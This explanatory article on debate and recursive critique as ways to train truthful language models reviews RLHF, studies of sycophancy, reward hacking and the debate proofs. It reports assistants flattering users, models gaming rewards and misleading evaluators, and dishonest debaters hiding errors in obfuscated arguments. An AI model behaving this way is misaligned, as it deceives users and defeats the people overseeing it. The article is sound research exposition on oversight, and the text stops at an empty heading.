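# Debate and recursive critique as ways to train truthful language models

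## Why look for an alternative to training on human preferences?

Debate and recursive critique are two proposed ways of training language models to give true answers. In both, a second model criticizes the first model's answer, and a judge (a person or another model) decides whether to accept the answer. Proponents offer them as ways to replace or correct preference training, in which a developer rewards a model for the kind of answer that people prefer. Most chat assistants have had some form of preference training. But people sometimes prefer an agreeable or persuasive answer to a true one, and a model trained on their preferences can learn to favor such answers over true ones.

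### How preference training works

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of it. They then train it on example answers written by people or other models, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training comes next, and its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. From many thousands of such comparisons, developers train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They adjust the numbers until the differences between them predict the raters' choices, usually with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B):

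P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Answer A warmly agrees and adds some history, while answer B says this is a myth. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the formula converts the difference of 1 into 0.73, a prediction that 73% of raters would pick A. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, and truth affects those scores only to the extent that raters noticed it and cared about it.

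Then comes the reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal of this loop as maximising

average score − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, and it keeps that distribution from moving too far. The number β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. In the best possible solution, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and A scores one point higher. At β = 1, the probability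 of A rises from 50% to 73%. At β = 3, it reaches 95%, so the model gives A nearly every time, although about one rater in four prefers B.

The answer about the Great Wall is a case of sycophancy, which means telling people what they already believe or want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues prove when training of this kind increases it. Under light training pressure, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers score higher, on average, than correcting ones. Under heavy pressure the average can be misleading, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores may outweigh all the rest. The size of the effect also depends on how undecided the model was before training, since there is very little to amplify in a model that almost always corrects the user.

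### Approval is not the same as truth

Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better. In a well-known early case, a boat in a racing video game circled endlessly, hitting the same target for points. Anyone watching could see that it wasn't racing well, but reward hacking can be harder to detect in language models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem by separating three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it correct, and the automatic score that stands in for that person during training. Training optimizes the automatic score. If the score and the ratings both rise while correctness stays the same, the developer will think the model has improved when it hasn't. Spot checks don't help much, because the checker has the same weaknesses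 that the model has learned to exploit.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the classic study of sycophancy in assistants, tested five assistants of the time from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four kinds of task. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, they often backed down; Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. When the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the error, even though each could name the right poet if asked.

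To see whether human ratings were partly to blame, the same team took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers. The team then wrote up 266 common misconceptions and compared the scores that Claude 2's reward model gave to different replies. A polished sycophantic reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet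 access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 sampled answers reduced two of the three forms the researchers tracked. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that training began.

Wen and colleagues tested a more worrying possibility, that training makes wrong answers harder to catch. They trained small models on questions about long stories and on programming problems, then paid 35 readers and 10 student programmers to check the outputs, with three minutes per question and ten per program. RLHF raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely changed the share that were correct. Evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers after training,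 up from 41%, in one version of the story task, and 48%, up from 30%, in programming. They were persuaded by invented statistics and selective quotation. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and it produced tangled code that passed every test the evaluators wrote but was still wrong.

These 2024 figures are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the reward model for the story task received the question and the argument but not the story. The model in training received a story cut so short that, in roughly 86–88% of cases, it did not contain enough information to answer the question. With a newer base model, the full text and a few other changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, the opposite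 of the original result. The 2024 figures are more relevant to an extreme case, in which the reward comes from something with no access to the evidence. Even there the result looks fragile, because with the newer model and the old cuts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The three researchers reran only one of the three set-ups, did not repeat the human study, and do not dispute the general risk.

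### Sycophancy in deployed models

The best-known failure in a released product came in April 2025. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because the numbers were favourable. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher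 at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's own specification for its models includes a section against sycophancy.

This case is a clear example of user approval diverging from quality in a real product. It is weaker evidence against preference training in general, because the suspected signal was clicks from users in the middle of a conversation rather than comparisons by instructed raters, and because, by OpenAI's account, another reward had been limiting the problem.

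By 2026, sycophancy varied widely from model to model. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to tempt them into agreeing with doubtful claims, and counted how often each model failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. The rates ran from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Models also gave in more often to users who sounded closed to disagreement, 34% of the time compared with 14% for the most open. Because the messages were designed to elicit sycophancy, these figures don't show how often it occurs in everyday use.

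Measurement of sycophancy is still weak. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, counted five ways researchers measure sycophancy and found that researchers do not test how people perceive it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which phrasing the user's message as a question instead of an assertion changed the score substantially. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did check their automatic grader against human labels, and it agreed on about 92% of items.

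Researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three open models at every stage of training on three sycophancy tests. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. This fits the older finding that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. But the models are small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and much of their fine-tuning data came from larger models that had themselves been through preference training, so preference training may have contributed indirectly. On balance, human ratings seem to be a cause of sycophancy but not the only one.

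### Could better ratings solve it?

One response is that the method is fine and the ratings need work, and results from 2026 give this view a good deal of support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the answers in three public preference datasets and measured how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Much of this preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, which softens the 2023 reading of the Anthropic data. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader marked as invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned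 slightly against it. So the choice of raters and their instructions can change even the direction of the bias. The researchers recommend using more representative raters and rebalancing the data before training, but they didn't train a model on these datasets to test this.

Developers can also correct the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising during training, while keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary RLHF would produce. But the penalty only keeps sycophancy at the starting model's level, which is already high if Yang and colleagues are right.

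The strongest point in favour of the reply is that one developer got inappropriate agreement down to 0.18% on a hard test and, as far as outsiders know, did not use debate training to do it. If flattery were the only problem, the case for a new method would be weak.

The harder problem arises when raters cannot tell which answer is right. In those 3,298 messages, somebody had marked in advance which claims deserved a challenge. A rater comparing two long proofs, or two readings of a medical literature they don't know, has no such guide. Careful instructions and a more diverse pool of raters don't correct an error that none of them can see. Hiring experts helps until the work becomes too difficult for them or takes more time than they have. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising a model on tasks that its supervisor cannot fully check unaided, and Sharma and colleagues already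 listed debate among them as a possible remedy for sycophancy.

### AI raters and automatic checks

Developers have two other widely used substitutes for the human rater. With AI feedback, a language model compares or scores answers according to written criteria. This is cheap and unaffected by fatigue, but somebody has to write the criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to turn 20 values that sound desirable, such as supportiveness and empathy, into grading instructions, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each value, they also produced instructions favouring its opposite, then trained a small Llama model using each set.

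After 1,000 steps, the models trained to please these judges agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values. The gap was 0.3 percentage points at step 10 and was still widening at the end. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they looked likely to cause trouble; 20 values chosen at random gave gaps in both directions. Still, the result shows that an AI judge can reward agreement without anyone having asked for it. An AI judge looking at a single answer may know more than a human judge, but it can also reward a mistake that it fails to notice.

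With verifiable rewards, a program scores the model by comparing its final answer with a known solution or running its code against tests. The score doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, so a flattering tone doesn't raise it. Shapira and colleagues argue that when such a reward goes wrong, the fault lies in how someone specified the check, as with the two simplest tests in the programming experiment.

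Training on verifiable rewards needs an answer key or a test. Most of what people ask has neither, such as whether a contract clause is risky, whether a summary of the evidence is fair, or whether a plan will work. Good habits learned in mathematics also may not carry over to everything else. In OLMo 3, one of the three models that Yang and colleagues followed, training on verifiable rewards was the last stage and raised the model's tendency to echo the user's opinions by 11.7 points. The same kind of stage changed little in Tülu 3, another of the three, so the OLMo 3 result is only a warning based on a single model.

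### What debate and recursive critique would change

Debate and recursive critique are aimed at the remaining questions, where someone has to judge the answer because it can't simply be checked. Both methods keep the human preference training's judge but show the judge more than answers. In a debate that starts from a proposed answer, the judge also sees another model's attempt to show that the answer is wrong, and the first model's defence. Recursive critique applies the same idea to the criticism: if the judge can't tell whether an objection is sound, another model criticises the objection, and the judge rules on what should be an easier question.

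Debate and recursive critique also change what earns the reward. Preference training rewards a model when the judge likes its answer. In debate, the proposer is rewarded when its answer holds up against the critic's objections, and the critic is rewarded for refuting it. This trains the critic to find errors that a hurried rater would miss, such as an invented quotation or an untested edge case. The reward still depends on a judge's verdict, so a model can still win by fooling the judge. Proponents hope this is harder when an opponent is rewarded for exposing the deception.

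## How does a debate game work, and why might the honest side win?

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the idea of training a model against an opponent that exposes its errors. They proposed a game between two copies of the same model. Each player answers a question, then the two take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither can profit by letting the other's mistake pass.

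Each player chooses which answer to defend, and nobody tells either one to lie. Both may choose the same answer, whereas the organisers of a school debating contest assign the sides. A player can also win by refuting a single point, even if its opponent made several others. Competitive debaters lose marks for every point they leave unanswered.

### Training by self-play

After each game, reinforcement learning makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. Because the model plays against copies of itself (self-play), its opponent improves as it does. It starts against a beginner, and as it gets better at lying, its opponent gets better at criticising lies. Programs had already reached superhuman strength at Go and chess through self-play. Human verdicts are expensive, so developers could train a reward model on a sample of them and let it judge most of the games, much as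 in RLHF. Irving and colleagues argue that this reward model could be weaker than the players, on the assumption that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

All of this happens during training. Once the model is in use, the developer can drop the debate and have the model give users only its opening answer. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, explains why that answer should be enough. A well-trained first player picks whichever answer gives it the best chance of winning, so if honest answers are the easiest to defend, it will open with an honest one, whether or not anyone is there to challenge it.

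### One line of argument

The 2018 paper's main example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time, which the judge hadn't thought of. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and he wins if Alice has no reply.

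The judge might have felt sure after the second statement, and again after the third, and would have been wrong at least once. So the game continues until one player no longer expects to change the judge's mind. Alice also can't avoid losing by switching from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through. Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska, and she concedes the game by abandoning Alaska.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, picture all the possible arguments as a branching tree, with a single debate following one path through it. In another branch of the debate over whether to visit Alaska or Bali, Alice says that Bali is too hot, Bob says that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. Alice loses there too. If she is good at predicting which arguments will win, she will have chosen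 her best path in the actual debate, so her defeat is evidence that she would have lost on the others. If she failed to think of a strong point, or if Bob is much the better debater, the result is only weak evidence that Bali is the better choice.

### Why a lie might be harder to defend

A numerical example shows the advantage of honesty more exactly. Suppose a proposer claims that 1,024 payments in a ledger add up to £50,300. The true total is £50,000, but the proposer has counted payment 731 as £340 instead of £40. The judge has time to look up a single payment but not to add up all of them.

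In each round, the proposer states a total for each half of the payments in dispute, and the critic picks the half it thinks is wrong. The game continues with that half. Ten halvings reduce 1,024 payments to one:

| Stage | Payments in dispute | Proposer's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1–1,024 | £50,300 | £50,000 |
| After round 1 | 513–1,024 | £25,500 | £25,200 |
| After round 2 | 513–768 | £12,900 | £12,600 |
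| After round 9 | 731–732 | £390 | £90 |
| After round 10 | 731 | £340 | £40 |

In each round, the judge checks that the two halves add up to the total the proposer has just defended. At the end, the judge looks up payment 731. In all, the judge does ten additions and one look-up. A ledger with about a million payments would need only ten more rounds.

The proposer could try to hide the error by overstating one half by £1,000 and understating the other by £700, but then the critic can pursue either half, since both are false. Two true halves can't add up to a false whole, so the critic always has a false half to pursue. If the proposer is honest, every subtotal is true, and the last payment will match the ledger whichever halves the critic picks.

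Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting prime numbers. It illustrates what they call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The liar has to keep inventing details consistent with everything it has said, while the critic needs to find only one that is false. They leave the claim for experiments to settle, and it may hold for some kinds of question but not others.

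OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post announcing the paper, describes a game played in ordinary language, in which two people see a photograph that the judge cannot see. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat, and marks a small rectangle as the cat's green eye. Bob, arguing that it shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob must then tell another lie to defend the last one, and eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal to the judge. OpenAI staff played the game informally, and the honest player tended to win.

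Both examples end with something the judge can check. Players can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. In the ledger example, the critic can also easily work out which half is wrong. But in a long argument about a hard question, the critic may be sure that the conclusion is false without being able to find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit this with obfuscated arguments.

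### What an ideal debate could settle

Irving and colleagues show how hard a question a debate could settle if everything went well, using a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require. They replace the human judge with a program that makes no mistakes but must finish in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The problems that such a judge could solve alone form the class P.

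NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that this judge can check. Suppose an engineer has 100 switches and a list of conditions, and asks whether any setting of the switches satisfies them all. There are 2^100 settings, a 31-digit number, and no known method avoids an impossibly long search in the worst case. But if a model produces a setting that works, the judge can check the conditions one by one. So a judge who reads one answer and the evidence for it can settle questions in NP. A perfect rater in preference training is in roughly the same position, since the model may find solutions that the rater could never have found, as long as the rater can recognise them.

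PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists think it is much larger, although nobody has proved this. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Showing the judge a good opening move proves nothing, because the move has to survive every possible reply. Written out in full, the claim is

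there is a move x₁ such that, for every reply x₂, there is a move x₃ such that, for every reply x₄, … the first player wins.

Two debaters can test this claim by playing the game. The proposer makes the choices that follow "there is", and the critic makes the choices that follow "for every". The judge counts the score at the end, which even a novice who understands none of the moves can do. The proposer can force a win if the claim is true, and the critic can if it is false. If both play perfectly, a single game settles the question, while a full proof would have to cover every possible game.

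Theorists already knew that every problem in PSPACE can take this alternating form, so for each one, optimal debate before some polynomial-time judge gives the right answer. The number of turns has to grow with the length of the question. With a fixed number of turns, the argument covers only the levels between NP and PSPACE.

The judge may not have to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every step of the judge's calculation and the other points to one step that is wrong. The judge reads the pointer and checks that step. If the calculation takes m elementary steps, the judge reads at most log₂(m) + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion steps. The debaters in this proof still have unlimited computing power.

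### Perfect players and a perfect judge

The 2018 theorem also relies on the very strong assumption of unlimited computing power. It assumes that the players always find a winning move if there is one and that the judge always evaluates the final position correctly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect any real model to solve all of PSPACE. They offer it as a reason to think that a model could learn to truthfully answer questions the judge couldn't answer alone.

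Training might not lead to optimal play. The 2018 paper describes one way it could go wrong. Both players learn to be honest, and with no lies left to catch, they gradually forget how to catch them. Then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Mixing in opponents from earlier in training sometimes prevents such cycles, but nobody had proved that self-play would settle on honesty. Theorists have since looked for rules that make honesty easier to reach, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a version of the game in which honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

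Even so, a player has to discover the winning strategy. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who have to learn what the judge will accept, one verdict at a time. They construct a problem in which opposed debaters can give the wrong answer in half of all rounds, while debaters who work together make at most one mistake. That result assumes the cooperating debaters want the right answer, and a developer who can't recognise the right answer has no direct way of rewarding them for it. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both players for honesty and saw the same difficulty, because the two could agree on a consistent lie and neither would have a reason to expose it.

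Lechner and colleagues prove that in debate, a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause several times as many wrong answers from the model, and that for some problems the multiple can be arbitrarily large. By comparison, a model trained on labelled examples can usually get its error rate close to the share of wrong labels. A judge who is right 95% of the time therefore may not produce a model that is right about 95% of the time. These results are worst cases in artificial problems, so they don't show how much a typical judge's errors would matter.

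Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps only if the judge is above some threshold of ability. A judge who can follow an argument and will give up a bias once someone points it out should do better with a debate than without one. With a judge below the threshold, the players would learn to win by exploiting the judge's biases, and debate would make the answers worse. Only experiments with people can show whether human judges are above that threshold.

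### The 2018 image experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network trained to name a digit from only a few of its bright pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six randomly chosen pixels, and a version trained on four pixels was right 48.2%.

In the debate, both players saw the whole image. At the start, one claimed the true digit and the other claimed a false one. They then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which saw only those pixels and chose between the two digits. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. OpenAI's intuitive explanation is that an image of a 5 probably contains more pixels that make it look like a 5 than pixels that make it look like a 6. The judge did much better than it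 did with random pixels, even though half of the pixels came from a player trying to mislead it.

Part of the gain came from requiring the liar to name a digit. This left the debate judge with two digits to choose between, while the judge who saw random pixels had to choose among ten. The researchers partly made up for this by letting the liar try all nine false digits and counting any success as a win for the liar. They also ran a version in which the liar named no digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one. The honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. These results are more comparable to the random-pixel baseline, and they are 15 and 11.5 percentage points above it.

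The experiment did not train any debaters. The players chose their pixels with a search program that tried 10,000 continuations per move and could consult the judge freely, so the experiment did not test whether self-play would find good strategies. The researchers also decided in advance who would be honest, so no player had to learn that honesty was the better strategy. The experiment used no human judges and no language. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake one, whereas a debater using language can invent a quotation. The judge was handicapped by missing information, which is easier to fix than an inability to follow the reasoning.

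### When the honest side loses

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) ask which questions favour honesty even when both debaters play perfectly. They measure a debate by its error, the distance between the true answer and the answer that wins under optimal play. A debate promotes truth if this error is zero, or close to it, in every possible state of the world.

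One simple debate game is modelled on the image experiment. The world is a long list of facts, the question depends on some of them, and each debater can reveal a fixed number of facts, N. The debaters reveal only true facts, because the judge could check and punish a false one. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on each fact, but ignores the debaters' choice of which facts to show. A debater scores well if its answer is closer than its opponent's to what the judge believes at the end.

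Debate promotes truth if the question depends on no more than N facts, since either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on even one more fact, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

A numerical example shows the failure called an unfair question. A machine runs only if all 20 of its parts work. The judge initially thinks each part is as likely to work as not, but in fact they all work. Each debater can reveal ten facts. One debater shows the judge ten working parts, and the other talks about the colour of the casing. The judge now puts the chance that the remaining ten parts all work at (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%, and concludes that the machine almost certainly doesn't run, even though neither debater has lied. Worse, a debater who foresees this will answer 0.1% from the start, because that answer wins. Hubinger raises the more general worry that if more complex arguments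 are harder to defend, regardless of whether they are true, honesty won't always be the winning strategy.

A more sensible judge would wonder why the second debater never named a broken part. The debate would also go differently if the first debater could claim that all 20 parts work and challenge its opponent to name one that doesn't, because a single look-up would then settle it, as it does with the ledger. Kovařík and Carey leave such general claims out of their model but say these claims are probably critical to the success of debate. The machine example is therefore better evidence against debates that only exchange facts than against the 2018 proposal, in which players can make a broad claim and must defend it.

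Other failures in the model don't depend so obviously on that omission. A dishonest debater can keep raising plausible problems that each take one statement to mention and several to explain away, until the honest side runs out of turns. Or the judge may change sides after every statement, so that whoever speaks last wins.

Debate is much safer for some questions, such as those where the facts are independent pieces of evidence, as they roughly are when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each fact then shifts the judge's belief by an amount that doesn't depend on the others. Both debaters lead with their strongest points, the order of speaking makes no difference, and the remaining error depends only on the evidence that neither had time to mention. Kovařík and Carey also conclude from their model that if swapping the order of the speakers changes the result substantially, the debate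 is probably not tracking the truth.

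## Can a dishonest debater win with an argument too large to check?

The critic in the ledger example could work out which half was false, but in a harder argument it may know only that there is an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that people defending false answers could exploit this. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and said they knew of no way to prevent it.

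### Debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of judges who could reason carefully but found the physics hard. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Dishonest debaters had many simple tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to counter them. To stop debaters dodging questions, they made each side list its claims and then debate one of them in the next round. To stop debaters changing what they meant by a word, they introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater. The copy has seen only the earlier part of the debate, so it can't choose the meaning that later becomes convenient. Human debaters can't be copied, so in one version a team-mate answered instead.

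One tactic still worked after these changes. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then argues that the subclaim is true and supports its answer. After doing this many times, it will either be defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions that the false answer follows easily. Neither debater knows which assumptions are false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

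A version in formal logic shows how well this can hide an error. To defend a false claim F, a debater can pick an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, only the second claim is false. If A is false, only the first is false, because an "if" statement counts as true when its condition isn't met. The debater can split both claims again in a similar way, using new statements, giving four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 claims is false.

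Suppose a debate follows a single path through this argument, as it did with the ledger. The honest critic has to guess at each of the ten splits, so it reaches the false claim once in 1,024 debates. In the others, the judge checks a true claim and the liar wins. A developer would need to run about 710 debates on the same question to have an even chance of catching the lie. With 20 splits, the developer would need about 727,000.

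### Why the critic can't just say so

The honest critic can tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano use prime numbers to show how a critic can know that an error exists without being able to find it. A quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime without finding its factors. A liar who says the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that no range contains an actual factor. The critic knows that this is false for some range but can't tell which without factoring the number. Some encryption systems are secure only because nobody knows a fast way to do that.

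Barnes and Christiano don't think this lie would work, because the critic could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so the failure to name one proves little. In the physics debates, the honest debater had no such easy explanation. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. An expert who has solved many similar problems may sense that the opposing argument is oddly clumsy but be unable to turn that feeling into steps a layperson can check.

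The evidence comes from a small group of people who were looking for weaknesses in debate and hadn't systematically asked other experts to search for the flaws in their obfuscated arguments. Such arguments were less clearly useful in free-form debates, because a liar had many other ways to confuse the judge. The work shows that people can construct obfuscated arguments on ordinary questions, but not how often trained models would.

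Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify arguments that are short enough for a random search to find a flaw, and arguments that are robust enough to fail only if they contain many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind. Theorists have since proposed new debate rules that deal with part of the problem.

### Writing out the whole argument

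*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the proposer to write out its argument in full. In the simplest version, the proposer carries out a task and records every step. The critic reads the record and points to a step it thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step.

If the task takes T steps, the honest side's work grows in proportion to T × log T, only slightly faster than the task. The number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The guarantee holds even if the liar has unlimited computing power. An honest critic can find the liar's error by going through the record, because each step is small enough to check. In the prime-number example, the liar would have to write out a test of every possible factor, which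 would make the record far too long to produce.

A second version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves one out as clearly flawed. It must also predict what share of human raters would agree, say 75%. If the critic objects, the developer asks raters, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. If the critic doesn't object, the protocol settles each such decision by a random draw with the stated probability. Both debaters contribute to the random number, so neither can control it.

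If the right answer is yes, an honest proposer gets the judge to accept it at least 60% of the time. If the right answer is no, an honest critic keeps the judge from accepting a yes more than 40% of the time. The developer can widen the gap by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict.

This version saves much work only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to individual judgements. The theorem measures this sensitivity with a number K. If the probability of each human judgement shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the task. Even at K = 1, though, the formula in the published protocol requires around 20 million ratings to settle one objection, because the proof was designed to show how that number grows, not to keep it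 small.

The larger limitation is that the proposer must be able to write out an argument that a person could, with enough patience, check from beginning to end. A model that writes software would have to document why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. This gives up much of the appeal of the 2018 proposal, in which debaters could explore a vast argument while spelling out only one path through it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately, and they leave open what happens when that judgement is wrong.

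### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the same three researchers went back to debates that follow a single path. The main theorem in an early version contained an error. Three new co-authors found and corrected it, and the description here follows the revision of July 2026. One model, the prover, makes and divides claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely they are to be true. A debate runs as follows:

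1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol works out what those probabilities imply for the claim that the prover has just split. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses in the same way.
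5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. The prover also earns a payment at the start if the estimator's first probability favours its answer.

The estimator never has to find the error. Suppose the prover splits the argument with 1,024 steps, one of them false, into four parts, then splits one of those into four, and so on for five rounds. The estimator correctly rates the conclusion as false. For the first four parts, it reports that exactly one is false and, because it can't identify which, gives each a 75% chance of being true. These figures are consistent with its verdict on the conclusion, so the prover gains nothing. After the second split, it gives each new part about a 94% chance, which is again consistent with its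 earlier estimates. By the fifth, the prover is left with a single step that the estimator rates as 99.9% likely to be true.

If the prover bets that this figure is too low, it gains about 0.001 in 1,023 debates out of 1,024 and loses about 0.999 in the remaining one, so on average it gains nothing. It could do better only with information about where the false step is, and the proof shows that an estimator with somewhat more computing power can take account of any such information.

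Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can secure a certain minimum payoff against any estimator. They also prove that, for any prover, some estimator limits its average payoff to about that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that is right half the time can therefore expect no more than about half that minimum against such an estimator. If training reaches the point where the estimator always plays its best reply and the prover can't improve, the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly.

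The proof shows that a good, reasonably small estimator exists, but not that training will find one, because it constructs the estimator using a calculation that needs the true answers, which the developer doesn't have. The bound on the estimator's size also multiplies by eight for every extra subclaim in a split. Four subclaims contribute a factor of 4,096, and ten a factor of more than a billion, so the prover has to split its claims into only a few parts at a time.

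### What stability excludes

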